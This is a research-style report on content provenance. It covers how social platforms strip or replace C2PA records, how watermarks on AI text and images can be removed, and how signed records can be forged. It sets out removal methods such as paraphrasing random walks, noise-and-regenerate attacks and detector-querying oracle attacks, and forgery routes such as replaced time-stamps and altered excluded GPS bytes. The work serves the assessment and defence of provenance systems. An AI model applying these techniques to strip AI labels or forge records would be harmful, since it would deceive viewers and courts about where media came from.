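A signed record helps a reader only if it is still with the file when the reader sees it. Many people see pictures and videos on social media, so whether the record stays attached often depends on how a few large platforms handle the files they receive. Tests between October 2025 and July 2026 found that few records or labels got through, for several reasons.

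### Deleted, kept silently or replaced

A platform can fail to pass on a record in three ways, with different consequences for the viewer and for anyone who later checks a downloaded copy.

| What the platform does | What a viewer sees | What a downloaded copy contains |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes the record | Nothing | No record |
| Keeps the record but doesn't display it | Nothing | The full record |
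| Reads the record, adds its own label, then deletes the record | The platform's label | No record |

Testers who check only the screen can't tell whether a platform deleted a record or kept it without showing a label. If they check only downloaded files, they miss any label the platform showed before deleting the record.

Replacing the record with a label harms casual viewers least. YouTube, for example, adds a disclosure to a video's expanded description when valid Content Credentials indicate that AI made the entire video. But viewers have to trust YouTube's label, and anyone who downloads the video and posts it elsewhere shares a file without the record.

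Platforms may also read records without telling anyone. Andy Parsons of Adobe told Indicator in 2025 that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally.

### One video on eight platforms

*We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (The Washington Post, 2025) tested eight platforms with a video made in Sora, OpenAI's video app. Before posting the video with the default settings, reporters confirmed that its Content Credentials named Sora and included the phrase "Issued by OpenAI". None of the platforms kept the record or let users see it. Only YouTube disclosed anything. Its label, "Altered or synthetic content", didn't mention AI and appeared in a description that viewers have to click to open.

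The test used only one upload per platform, but a second would probably have had the same result, because platforms usually run the same software on every similar file. If survival were instead a matter of chance, one failure would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a platform that preserved up to 95% of records. The test is good evidence about Sora videos posted with default settings in October 2025, but weak evidence about photographs, other settings or later dates.

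Only some of the missing labels were broken promises. TikTok and LinkedIn had said in 2024 that they would use Content Credentials to label AI video. Meta and Pinterest had made that promise only for images, and Snapchat had no apparent connection to the standard. Some Sora videos also never had a record, because the version of Sora for software developers didn't add one.

### Why labels went missing in a larger audit

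Indicator's March 2026 audit measured how often five platforms labeled more than 200 AI-made images and videos. IPTC then worked out which kinds of metadata each platform seemed to read. OpenAI and Google record that an item is AI-made in a C2PA manifest, while Meta's AI tool records it in an ordinary, unsigned metadata field that IPTC defined.

| Platform | Share labelled | What it appeared to recognise |
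|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | C2PA records from OpenAI and Google, but not Meta's field |
| Pinterest | 67% | OpenAI's C2PA records and Meta's field, but not Google's C2PA records |
| YouTube | About 50% | All of OpenAI's items, but not Meta's field |
| TikTok | About a third | Not Meta's field |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images | Meta's field on some images, but not C2PA records |

LinkedIn and Pinterest each recognised the output of two of the three companies, which would explain their 67% if each company's tools had made a third of the items. Pinterest missed Google's records because its software handled only the simpler version of the C2PA standard, which OpenAI uses, and not the version Google uses. These labels went missing because the software couldn't interpret the metadata, whatever the platform did with the file afterwards. IPTC recommends that AI companies write the statement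 in both places.

The audit therefore measured labelling, not the survival of records. LinkedIn shares the top score even though it strips the record from the copy it displays. A platform that preserved every record but showed none of them would have scored zero.

Indicator's first audit, in October 2025, found labels on only 169 of 516 posts, about 33%. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55%. By March every platform except Instagram had improved, partly because Google had begun attaching C2PA records more consistently. The selection of tools also changed. For example, the October test included TikTok's own AI tool, whose output was the only AI content that TikTok labelled. The two audits are reasonable evidence of progress but don't show how much of it came from the platforms.

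A missing label is hard to interpret even with the better scores. If 30% of the images on a feed were AI-made, with equal numbers from each of these three companies, an unlabelled image would have about a 12% chance of being AI-made at LinkedIn's rate and about a 27% chance at Instagram's.

### Fifteen records in 6,845 images

IPTC also runs Metawatch, a program that fetches images from websites and checks each for a C2PA manifest. According to IPTC's *C2PA content credentials*, Metawatch found manifests on 15 of 6,845 images, or 0.22%. Thirteen were valid, one had an expired certificate, and one no longer matched its image. Such a mismatch typically happens when a content delivery network, which stores and serves copies of a site's files, recompresses the image.

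Few of the 15 came from the newsroom signing that supporters of records hope for. OpenAI had signed six, Adobe three and the design company Canva two. IPTC had signed the other four, and four of the finds came from its website. Without that site, the share falls to about 0.16%.

The crawl can't show how many records publishers lost, because Metawatch sees only the published image. If *a* is the share of images that had a manifest before publication and *s* the share of those manifests that survived it, the crawl measures only the product:

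*as* = 0.0022.

Publishers could have started with manifests on 0.22% of images and lost none, or started with manifests on 10% and lost about 98% of them. The remedy would be more signing in the first case and better publishing software in the second.

The four crawls from May to July also don't establish a trend. They found 4, 5, 15 and 15 manifests, and the share rose from 0.09% to 0.22%. With so few manifests, adding a handful of sites to the sample could produce that increase.

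### Why platforms remove metadata

Platforms rarely show the file a user uploaded. They decode it and write several new files, perhaps a small one for a phone on a slow connection and a large one for a television. The new files contain the original metadata only if the software copies it.

Leaving metadata out also saves space, which matters most for small images. Suppose a thumbnail is 20 kilobytes and its manifest, with a preview picture and certificates, is 50. Keeping the manifest would make the file three and a half times as large. The same manifest would add only 1% to a 5-megabyte video, so size is a poor reason to strip records from video. The standard also allows a platform to keep the manifest outside the file and link to it.

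Copying the manifest into each new file wouldn't be enough, because the hard binding would no longer match. As with any other edit, the platform has to sign a new manifest for each version, which requires signing keys and a change to the system that processes every upload.

Privacy is a more principled reason to delete metadata. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2713* (2026), an analysis of a bill on provenance data, notes that a photograph's metadata may include the precise location where it was taken. Someone who posts a picture taken at home may not know this, and deleting all the metadata is the simplest way to protect them.

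Signed records can add to the risk. *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (Masnick, 2026) retells a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS. A documentary filmmaker uses C2PA-enabled software because her distributors require it, and gives her name, email address and country when she installs it. She later wants to send footage of corporate wrongdoing to investigative reporters anonymously, but the record might identify her. World Privacy Forum points out that C2PA, in its own assessment of possible harms, accepts that people could lose control over personal information.

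To protect privacy, a platform could remove a name and a location but keep the statement that a certain AI system made the picture. Because the record is signed, the platform would have to follow the standard's procedure for deletions and sign a new manifest. It can therefore handle both re-encoding and privacy without losing the whole record, but only if it signs what it publishes.

People who work with C2PA disagree about how hard it is to implement. Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director, told Indicator that platforms could implement it "tomorrow" and "simply need the will to prioritize it". Tech Policy Press' *What it now takes to establish a fact* reports that participants in a June event found the standard difficult to implement successfully, partly because it touches every step of creating content. Quinn is probably right about reading a record on upload and showing a label, since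 several platforms already do that for some files, but delivering a valid record with every resized copy is a much larger job.

### Signs of improvement

TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July 2026, which gives it a say in the standard's technical development. C2PA (2026) describes TikTok as an early and large-scale user of Content Credentials and reports that the company has labelled more than 3 billion items as AI-generated. That total combines Content Credentials with invisible watermarks and labels added by creators, so it doesn't show how many records TikTok read or whether any stayed with the files.

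A company's membership of the committee has been a poor guide to how its platforms behave. When The Washington Post ran its test, the owners of YouTube (Google), LinkedIn (Microsoft), and Facebook and Instagram (Meta) were all members.

The consultancy Rubinlake's *Digital Provenance* cites a more recent study, from June 2026 by AI Identifiers, in which only three of nine major platforms accepted C2PA-signed files automatically. Obstacles on the other six included limits on file transfers, moderation procedures and old publishing systems that strip metadata.

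Better platform support wouldn't answer every criticism. Rubinlake also cites a commentary by the research organisation RAND, *Overpromising on Digital Provenance and Security*, for its warning against promising more security than provenance systems can deliver. Supporters of C2PA mostly concede that an intact record doesn't make content true. The warning matters more for platforms, because a prominent label could lead viewers to trust a post more than its record justifies.

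### California's duty on platforms

California law requires large platforms to detect, show and keep provenance data from 1 January 2027. The requirement covers social media, file-sharing and mass messaging platforms and stand-alone search engines that had more than 2 million unique monthly users during the previous 12 months. AB 2713, which became law on 30 September 2026 (CalMatters, 2026), revised the requirement but kept the start date.

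Under the revised text, a platform must indicate whether provenance data identifies an item as AI-made, substantially altered by AI, or captured by a device such as a camera, and name the AI system or device where applicable. It must also let users inspect the data by displaying it, linking to a site that does, or offering it as a download. The original law let platforms offer a download of the content with its record attached. Copyright owners feared this would encourage piracy, so the download now contains only the provenance data, in a format that people can't easily attach to unrelated content.

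The ban on stripping provenance records applies to content that users upload, view or download, "to the extent technically feasible". Platforms don't have to keep or display personal information, which largely answers the privacy objection.

The law addresses both silent retention and replacing a record with a label. It is less clear about re-encoding, because it doesn't explicitly require a record to remain valid after the platform resizes a file. A platform could copy the old manifest into the new file and argue that it had stripped nothing, although a validator would report a mismatch. A platform that deleted the manifest could argue that preserving it wasn't feasible, but that argument would weaken once a competitor managed to preserve manifests.

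The duty covers only data that complies with or is interoperable with widely adopted specifications from an established standards body. C2PA records should qualify. IPTC's unsigned field may qualify too, and if it does, LinkedIn would have to start reading Meta's labels.

More content should have a record by then. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that another law enacted on 30 September, SB 1000, ended the exemption for AI systems with a million or fewer monthly users. Their makers must now include hidden disclosures in images, video and audio. SB 1000 also dropped the requirement to offer users a visible label, so viewers will depend more on platforms to display the hidden information.

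### Whether the loss is temporary

The tests described here all predate California's platform duty, and platforms can change their software at any time. To find out whether the losses will last, researchers would need to repeat the same test on the same platforms, starting before January to establish a baseline.

Researchers could upload the same signed files every month, including camera photographs, AI images and videos from several companies. Indicator found that whether a label appeared depended on the uploading device, so the researchers should post from both phones and computers. For each upload, they would record whether viewers see a label, whether the downloaded copy has a manifest, and whether that manifest matches the copy. Because they would have the originals, they could tell whether a missing manifest had been stripped or the file had never been signed, which Metawatch can't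 do.

The test wouldn't need many uploads. If 30 independent uploads of one kind of file all lost their records, we could be 95% confident that the survival rate for that kind was below about 10%. Testing more kinds of file would be more useful than posting thousands of similar ones. The uploads would need to come from several accounts, because a platform may introduce a change to some users first.

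If labels became common but downloaded copies still had no valid record, the cause would probably be how platforms process and deliver files. If valid records began to survive in January, the earlier losses would look more like a result of the platforms' priorities. Researchers should also run the test from accounts outside California, because a platform that preserved records for Californians but stripped them for everyone else would have shown that it was able to keep them.

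## Do watermarks survive deliberate removal?

Ordinary sharing strips most attached records but usually leaves a well-made watermark readable. Deliberate removal is harder to withstand. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under two assumptions, an attacker can remove any watermark without lowering the quality of the content. The proof rules out what they call strong watermarks, which no attacker with realistic computing power could remove without serious loss of quality. It leaves open the possibility of weak watermarks, which only have to withstand specified changes, such as a limited number of edited words.

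### The impossibility theorem

The first assumption is that the attacker can compute a quality score *Q*(*x*, *y*) between 0 and 1 for how well an output *y* answers a prompt *x*. The second is that they can make small random changes to an output, and that enough of these changes can turn any good output into any other good output without passing through bad ones. Many changes may spoil the output, as long as some minimum share of them doesn't.

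An attacker trying to remove a watermark doesn't have to preserve the text's meaning. A student who wants to hide that AI wrote an essay, for example, can change what it says as long as the result would earn the same grade.

In the proof, the attacker makes a random change, keeps it if the quality is at least as high as at the start, discards it otherwise, and repeats. This is a random walk among good outputs. After enough steps, the walk's position hardly depends on where it began, just as the order of a well-shuffled deck doesn't depend on the order before shuffling. Nothing in the walk uses the watermark's secret key, so the final output is almost independent of the key as well. The detector will then flag it about as often as it flags content that never had the watermark. If *u* is the false positive rate and *r* is the small remaining dependence on the starting point,

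P(detector finds no watermark) ≥ (1 − *u*)(1 − *r*).

When both are 1%, the attack succeeds at least 98% of the time. The simplest version of the theorem guarantees only about half that rate, because it assumes the walk works only for outputs of at least median quality. The proof depends on the low false positive rate that makes a watermark useful as evidence. A detector that rarely flags unmarked content must leave most good outputs unflagged, and the walk usually ends at one of these.

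Some prompts, such as a mathematics problem with a single correct answer in a fixed format, leave no room for the attack's random changes, but Zhang and colleagues argue that nobody could watermark such an answer either. The attacker doesn't need to know the key or even which watermark the company uses, and can use AI models much weaker than the one that produced the content.

Zhang and colleagues also expect progress in AI to help attackers more than defenders, because judging an output is usually easier than producing it. In a thought experiment, a prompt has many good answers, and a user adds an arbitrary condition that only one of them meets. A model capable enough to find that answer has no choices left in which to hide a watermark.

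### How the assumptions hold up for text

The theorem doesn't limit how many steps the attacker needs. Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025), in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, tested whether the attack is practical on three text watermarks, including the green-list scheme. They made up to 1,000 successive edits to a text and then asked AI models which of two starting texts it came from. In 4,555 tests, the models always identified the right one, although a few cases needed a stronger model. The walk was therefore still far from producing texts that didn't depend on the starting text.

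This weakens the proof's guarantee more than it protects the watermark. A text can lose its watermark long before it loses its subject and argument, so an attacker may succeed without completing the walk.

The results on quality are stronger evidence for the defenders. The best automatic judge scored only 77% against human judgements, on a measure that combines both kinds of error. The attacks removed the watermark from 26% of texts on average, but human reviewers thought that about 60% of the successful attacks they checked had made the text worse. If we count only attacks that preserved quality, the estimated success rate falls to about 10%. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues reported that their attack lowered the average z-score of green-list text from 6.2 to 1.6 with only minor damage to quality. They used GPT-4 as the judge, and the later results suggest that AI judges of that period were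 too lenient.

The 10% average understates what a competent attacker could do, because it covers 21 combinations of watermark and editing method, and an attacker would choose the most effective one. The best combination for the green-list watermark succeeded 23% of the time after the correction, and the best across all three watermarks succeeded 49% of the time. The 49% figure is based on reviews of only 20 texts, so the true rate could plausibly be from 30% to 63%.

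The experiment also used judges and editing models that are now old, and the theorem implies that better ones make the attack easier. Young and colleagues consider all text watermarks vulnerable to paraphrasing, by hand or with software. For example, OpenAI's textGrain becomes hard to detect once a quarter of the words change.

Both papers assume that the attacker lacks an equally good model that doesn't watermark its output. An attacker who had one could use it to generate a new answer instead of removing the watermark.

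### Why regeneration removes faint image watermarks

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, proved a narrower, quantitative result. It covers watermarks that change an image by at most a distance Δ, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The attacker adds random noise of strength σ to the image, then uses a generative model to reconstruct a clean picture.

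If the noise is large compared with the watermark, a noisy marked picture looks almost the same as a noisy unmarked one. The generative model works only from the noisy version, so it can't bring back the lost difference, and neither can any detector that anyone might invent later. At a false positive rate of *u*,

true positive rate ≤ 1 − Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − *u*) − *L*Δ/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. *L* measures how much the attack's internal representation of the picture magnifies or shrinks the watermark, and it equals 1 if the noise goes directly onto the pixels.

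| Watermark strength relative to noise (*L*Δ/σ) | Highest possible true positive rate when *u* = 1% |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% |
| 1 | 9% |
| 2 | 37% |
| 4 | 95% |

The last row shows only that the proof no longer rules out detecting 95% of the watermarks, not that a detector would find that many. A defender can therefore strengthen the watermark, though this risks visible flaws, and an attacker can respond by adding more noise, which may make the picture less faithful to the original. Zhao and colleagues also proved that a model that restores noisy unmarked pictures well will restore noisy marked ones almost as well, so the damage to the picture depends on the quality of generative models, which keeps improving.

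Their 2023 tests, now mainly of historical interest, fit this pattern. They used 500 photographs and 500 AI-made images with four watermarks, and regeneration removed three of the watermarks more than 99% of the time. Only heavy noise removed the fourth, StegaStamp. StegaStamp also altered the pictures far more than the others, with a mean squared error about 16 times that of the RivaGAN watermark, and left noticeable blurring.

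The proof probably covers SynthID's image watermark, because Google adds the watermark to finished pictures and limits the visible difference. The proof doesn't determine how much noise an attacker would need to remove the watermark, or how much the attack would degrade the picture. Both depend on how large SynthID's changes are and where in the image they lie.

### Watermarks in the structure of a picture

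Some designers have responded by no longer requiring the marked picture to be nearly identical to an unmarked one. A diffusion model, the most common kind of image generator, starts from random noise and gradually turns it into a picture. The Tree-Ring watermark hides a pattern in the starting noise. The detector runs the process backwards to estimate that noise and looks for the pattern. With the same prompt, the marked and unmarked pictures might both show an astronaut on a horse, but in visibly different scenes. The distance Δ between them is then so large that the bound is of little use to an attacker.

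When Zhao and colleagues tried their regeneration attacks on Tree-Ring, the detector still found at least 99.4% of the watermarks at a false positive rate of 1%. They say the drawback is that the watermark is more visible. This seems minor for AI images, since the user never sees the picture the generator would have made without it. The larger drawback is that nobody can add such a watermark to a photograph or a finished picture.

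The theorem of Zhang and colleagues still applies, because it concerns quality, not the distance between pixels. In *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough*, Goonatilake and Ateniese (2026) found the same in practice when they tested a more recent watermark, which is also built into generation and designed to be undetectable without the key. Zhao and colleagues' method removed it from only 2 of 186 images, but three other methods removed it from every image tested. A watermark's resistance to one attack is therefore weak evidence that it will resist others.

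### What removal does to the image

The largest public contest in these sources was Erasing the Invisible, held at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2024. According to *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (2025), it had two tracks with 300 watermarked images each. Entrants knew the watermarking method but not its settings in one track, and knew neither in the other. The organisers measured how many watermarks remained detectable at a false positive rate of 0.1% and combined eight measures of image quality into a second score.

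StegaStamp was the hardest of the four watermarks to remove in 2023, but *Watermark Overwriting Attack on StegaStamp algorithm* (2025) describes an entry that removed it from all 150 test images with a quality loss of 0.130, which the team considered minimal. Since the watermark survived in none of the 150 images, its true survival rate against this attack is probably below 2%. The entry came fifth among 65 participants, so this team was not the only one to succeed at this level. The result is now two years old and covers one watermark whose design was public.

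Removing a watermark may leave detectable traces even when the image looks clean. Goonatilake and Ateniese trained a separate detector for each of six removal methods, and each detector caught at least 99% of the processed images at a false positive rate of about 1%. They then tested 150 watermarked images for each of five methods, checking whether the watermark was gone, the picture stayed close to the original, and the forensic detector did not flag the image.

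| Removal method | Watermark gone | Close to original | No trace found | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised pixel changes | 150 | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided regeneration | 96 | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| Simple regeneration | 1 | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| Changes to the generator's internal representation | 150 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walk | 150 | 64 | 1 | 1 |

The third method comes from Zhao and colleagues, and the last is the attack from the impossibility proof. Only one image in 750 met all three conditions. But the first method removed every watermark and kept every picture close to the original, so the only remaining condition was getting past the forensic detector.

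That obstacle is weaker than the table suggests. Each detector was trained on examples of the removal method it had to detect, and the experiment doesn't show that it would detect a new one. Sharing images also makes the traces of removal harder to detect. After strong JPEG compression, the detector for the first method detected about 75% of processed images at a false positive rate of 1%, and about 28% at a rate of 0.1%. If fewer than 1% of images had gone through removal, most alarms at a false positive rate of 1% would be false.

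Attackers can also adapt. In one test, altered images evaded a fixed forensic detector 99.97% of the time, although a newly trained detector separated them from clean images perfectly. Goonatilake and Ateniese also proved that, under idealised assumptions, an attack could leave no trace.

The forensic evidence is also less useful for accountability than the lost watermark. SynthID can link an image to a company, whereas a trace of removal shows only that someone processed the image in a certain way, possibly for innocent reasons. When the researchers tested their detectors on images with light AI processing, 0.4% to 4% set off false alarms, but this processing was milder than the attacks. A photograph that someone had an AI tool redraw completely might look much like an image whose watermark had been deliberately removed.

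### Removal without intent

AI editing can remove a watermark even if the user doesn't know it is there. Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Editing Away the Evidence*, point out that many AI editors add noise to a picture and then reconstruct it according to the user's instructions, which is also how the regeneration attack works. If *a* is the share of the original picture's signal power that remains after the noise, and γ is the strength of the watermark, then

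watermark-to-noise ratio ∝ *a*γ² / (1 − *a*).

Reducing *a* from 0.9 to 0.1 lowers the ratio by a factor of 81. The reconstruction can weaken the watermark further, because the model has learned to produce natural pictures and treats the faint pattern as noise. Even a request to change one object can affect the whole image if the editor regenerates all of it.

The argument is sound for faint watermarks in pixels, but it doesn't establish how often real edits destroy them, because the paper's results tables contain hypothetical values. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) concludes more optimistically that watermarks survive standard editorial work and that mainly determined attackers remove them. The two views are compatible if standard work means cropping, compression and format changes. Fewer edits will be limited to these changes as newsrooms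 and phone users adopt AI editing tools.

Qi and colleagues also describe an opportunistic user who suspects that AI editing weakens watermarks, so picks an edit that could plausibly have another purpose. This person needs no special skill and can later say they only wanted better lighting. A missing watermark is therefore poor evidence that someone meant to hide an image's origin.

### Opening the detector to the public

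A watermark is of little use to a voter or a local newspaper if only the company can read it, but a public detector also lets attackers test whether they have removed the watermark. They can keep trying until the detector finds nothing, instead of releasing the image without knowing whether the removal worked. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, an attacker would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 90% chance in 22.

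The text experiments by Harel-Canada and colleagues give a rough measure of this advantage. An attacker who had to stop after a fixed number of edits removed the watermark 26% of the time. An attacker who could watch the detector's score and stop at its lowest point removed it 36% of the time, before any correction for damage to the text's quality.

A detector that returns a score helps attackers more than one that returns only yes or no, because the score shows whether each small change made progress. Limits on queries slow attackers down but don't guarantee safety. The 2024 contest, for example, limited entrants to five leaderboard submissions a day.

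Young and colleagues call these attempts oracle attacks and want safeguards before any company opens its detector. They suggest putting several watermarks in each item or using unique keys. For example, a company could let the public check one watermark and reserve a second for investigators, so that an attacker who removed the first wouldn't know whether the second remained. As other compromises, Google bans bulk queries and Anthropic restricts its detector to selected groups.

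Cryptography offers a way to let anyone run the detector without giving them the secret used for marking. *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (2025) gives conditions under which this is possible. The maker computes a content fingerprint of the picture, signs it, and hides both the fingerprint and the signature in the picture. If the signature takes δ bits, the fingerprint *n* bits, and the watermark can hold *c* bits, the method requires

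*c* ≥ δ + *n*.

Ed25519, a common digital signature, takes 512 bits, but the SynthID version described earlier holds only 136. Adding the watermark must also leave the fingerprint unchanged. Even if a designer solved both problems, the watermark would be weak in Zhang and colleagues' sense, because its guarantee would cover only a chosen set of changes. Attackers could also run the detector on their own computers, where no company could limit their queries.

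### The effort compared with deleting metadata

Deleting an attached record takes seconds and no skill, since a screenshot is enough. The picture looks the same, and the remover can open the new file to confirm that the record is gone. Removing a watermark is harder in each of these respects, but how much harder depends on who is trying.

| Person | Attached record | Watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Shares or edits without intent to hide | Often lost | Usually survives, unless an AI tool redraws the content |
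| Wants the label gone but makes little effort | Lost in seconds | Often survives a screenshot, but perhaps not a ready-made removal tool |
| Has skill and computing power but no detector | Lost in seconds | Often removable, with no confirmation and possible traces |
| Has skill and can query the detector | Lost in seconds | Easier to remove, and the attacker can confirm it |

The impossibility theorem covers an attacker beyond the last row of the table, who has a reliable judge of quality and as much time as the random walk needs. Real attackers have less reliable judges and less time. The slowest text attack that Harel-Canada and colleagues tested took 213 seconds per step on their equipment, so the full 100 steps would have taken almost six hours for one text, longer than most people would need to rewrite a 500-word article by hand.

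For images, most of the work of removing a watermark goes into developing the attack. A specialist may need weeks to find a method that works on a new watermark, but anyone with the resulting software can apply it to thousands of pictures. Zhao and colleagues published their code, as researchers often do so that others can check the results. A company can respond with a new watermark, but it can't add that watermark to copies already in circulation.

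Zhang and colleagues still see uses for weak watermarks, such as keeping AI text out of training data and making mass-produced misinformation or cheating harder. A spammer who posts 10,000 images a day may not bother to remove the watermark from each one, but someone trying to swing an election with a single fake has a strong reason to.

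## Can records and watermarks be forged?

A forged watermark misleads viewers about who made a picture, whereas removing a watermark leaves them not knowing. Suppose a forger attaches a record naming Reuters to a fake picture of a flooded railway station. Readers believe the flood happened, and Reuters has to explain a picture it never took. Someone who wants to hide a real flood could copy OpenAI's watermark onto a genuine photograph, which would discredit the photographer and make OpenAI look responsible for a hoax.

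Forgery also weakens the evidence from honest signals. Let π be the probability, before any check, that a certain company's AI made an image. Let *t* be the share of the company's images that still carry its signal, and *g* the share of all other images that carry it, through error or forgery. Then

P(company made it | signal found) = π*t* / (π*t* + (1 − π)*g*).

If π is 10%, *t* is 90% and *g* is 0.1%, the result is 99%. If removal halves *t*, the result falls only to 98%. But if *t* stays at 90% and forgeries raise *g* to 5%, it falls to 67%. A company whose tool made a harmful image could then falsely claim that someone had copied its mark, and one in three marked images would in fact carry a copied mark.

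### An outside analysis of C2PA

Nobody knows a practical way to forge a signature without the private key, so forgers of signed records look for weaknesses elsewhere, such as in the signing device or the validator. In April 2026, eleven researchers from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC), the forensics company Hacker Factor and the US National Security Agency published *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, which they describe as the first comprehensive independent security analysis of C2PA. The full paper covers version 2.2 of the specification, several validators, and C2PA's product certification programme.

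The team used a program called the Cryptographic Protocol Shapes Analyzer. Such tools assume an adversary who can intercept and change every message but can't break the cryptography. The researcher describes what one honest party has observed, such as a validator accepting a manifest, and the program works out every kind of history that could have led to that observation. If the camera and the validator hold different values for the same item in any of those histories, the protocol doesn't guarantee that they agree on it. UMBC's *Provenance and Authenticity Standards Assessment Working Group* chose formal methods because they can reveal structural weaknesses before companies build products on a protocol.

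The model showed that cameras and validators agree on a manifest's assertions but not on its time-stamp. The researchers then judged C2PA against the five goals in this table. C2PA claims only the first two, and the researchers consider the other three essential for any provenance system.

| Goal | Main reason the team says it fails |
|---|---|
| Validators detect changes to the manifest | They may accept signatures from revoked certificates |
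| Validators detect changes to the bytes that the hash covers | They may accept signatures from revoked certificates |
| Camera and validator agree on the time-stamp | Someone can replace the time-stamp |
| Validators agree with one another | Certified tools give contradictory results |
| Validators detect changes to any byte of the file | The hash can leave some bytes out |

Whether C2PA meets its own two goals therefore depends on how one treats compromised keys. In a February talk, the same team still said that C2PA makes changes to assertions detectable. Both judgements are defensible, because a forger without a key can't alter a manifest unnoticed, but a forger with a stolen key can sign anything, and many validators will accept it even after the owner has reported the theft.

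### Revoked certificates and the Nikon Z6 III

An issuer revokes a certificate whose key is no longer trustworthy. Revocation protects people only if validators check for it, and the C2PA specification makes the check optional for privacy reasons. A validator that does check must ask the issuer about one certificate at a time, which reveals to the issuer whose work someone is examining. On the Pixel 10, where each key signs a single photograph, the query could identify the photograph. The Maryland team would prefer revocation lists, which a validator downloads whole and searches privately, but the specification forbids them.

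Nikon's Z6 III shows what can happen without the check. Nikon added C2PA signing in a firmware update on 27 August 2025. About a week later, the photographer Adam Horshack found a flaw in the multiple-exposure mode that led the camera to sign a picture from another camera with no signing function. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), he later got it to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner. Horshack didn't need to extract the key, because the camera itself put a valid signature on a false record.

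Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and suspended the service, which stopped new cameras from receiving certificates. A camera that already had one could keep signing until its owner next connected it to Nikon's cloud service. Nikon then told users that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued. This also affected honest photographers, because their genuine pictures from those weeks had the same kind of certificate as the pug picture.

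The revocation probably took place in September 2025, although *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* gives November. Nikon sent its email a few days before PetaPixel's article of 22 September, which reports that Horshack's images already failed when he forced a validator to check for revocation. The Maryland team's summary, dated 23 April 2026, also describes a validator accepting the pug "over six months later", which fits a revocation in September but not one in November.

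By default, the available validators didn't check for revocation. In the Maryland team's test, Adobe's tool reported the signature on the pug image as valid, while another certified validator, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid. Neither mentioned the revocation. PetaPixel notes that C2PA's software kit already includes the code for the check, and Horshack asked the developers of one widely used validator to turn it on by default. Software makers could therefore fix much of this problem without waiting for a new version of the standard, though they would have to accept the loss of privacy.

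heise online's *Photo news* argues that few fake photographs probably resulted, because C2PA was still uncommon, but that a failure at the camera undermines every later link in the chain. It suggests that camera makers test one another's firmware before release. That would address a problem that revocation can't. Until someone discovered the flaw and Nikon withdrew the certificates, no signature check could have distinguished the pug from a real photograph.

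Even a flawless camera will sign a photograph of a screen that displays a fake. heise online argues that such a picture has little credibility if an unknown person publishes it, and that a record's value comes from the combination of photographer, place, time and device. This argument is reasonable for press agencies, whose photographers have reputations to lose, but it doesn't help much with an unknown witness.

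Nikon has been slow to restore the service. It was still off on 25 August 2026, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced* (2026). Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Z6III firmware update version 2.01 released* (2026), from October, lists no fix.

### False dates, false places and disagreeing validators

A forger can also make a genuine record show a false date. In C2PA, the camera signs the claim, and a time-stamping authority then signs the camera's signature together with the time. Nothing in the camera's signed data refers to the time-stamp, so a forger can replace it. The Maryland team did this to a test image, and validators displayed the new date without warning that it might not be the original.

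An honest authority stamps only the current time, so replacing a record's time-stamp with one from such an authority can make the record look newer but not older. Suppose an engineer photographs a cracked flood barrier on Monday, the barrier fails on Wednesday, and someone circulates the picture with a time-stamp from Friday. The new time-stamp correctly shows that the picture existed by Friday, but the circulated copy no longer shows that anyone knew of the crack before the barrier failed. If the engineer produces the original, there are two valid records with different dates. The team's remedy is to put a time-stamped statement inside the data that the camera signs.

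Locations have a similar weakness. The standard lets a signer leave some bytes out of the hard binding, besides those of the manifest itself. If *F* is the file and *E* the excluded part, the manifest stores

*H*(*F* without *E*),

so two files that differ only in *E* have the same hash. Google's Pixel 10 Pro puts the GPS location in *E*, which allows the owner to delete it later without breaking the signature. It also allows anyone else to change it. When the Maryland team inserted a false location, a certified validator called Proofmode Verify accepted the file and displayed the false location. For a photograph of a bombed hospital, the location may determine which army a court holds responsible.

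The team would handle deletions with additional signatures. For example, if a camera signed the location separately, the owner could delete the location and its signature together, but a validator would detect a changed location.

Certified validators sometimes disagree about the same file, including about whether AI made it. The team blames missing version numbers in manifests, rules that let validators ignore malformed fields, and a certification process that relies largely on companies' own reports and doesn't examine their code. Trust lists also cause confusion. Quinn (2025), of IPTC, explains that an older interim list remains in use alongside C2PA's official one, although C2PA no longer adds entries to it. Two validators that consult different lists could reach different verdicts even if neither is faulty.

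A genuine record can also start to look false. An image from a C2PA pilot by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. US law requires officials to keep federal election records for 22 months.

According to the Maryland team, version 2.3 of the C2PA standard (C2PA, 2026), dated 5 January, and the Pixel 10 Pro adopted some of the team's suggestions. Version 2.4, from April, addressed none of its remaining concerns. Young and colleagues report that C2PA's certification programme began enforcing security levels for signing certificates when version 2.3 was introduced. These levels apply to the software that signs records, but the Maryland team's complaint about certification is that C2PA sets no security requirements for the software that checks them. C2PA lists the Pixel 10 at the highest level, but this didn't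 prevent the false location.

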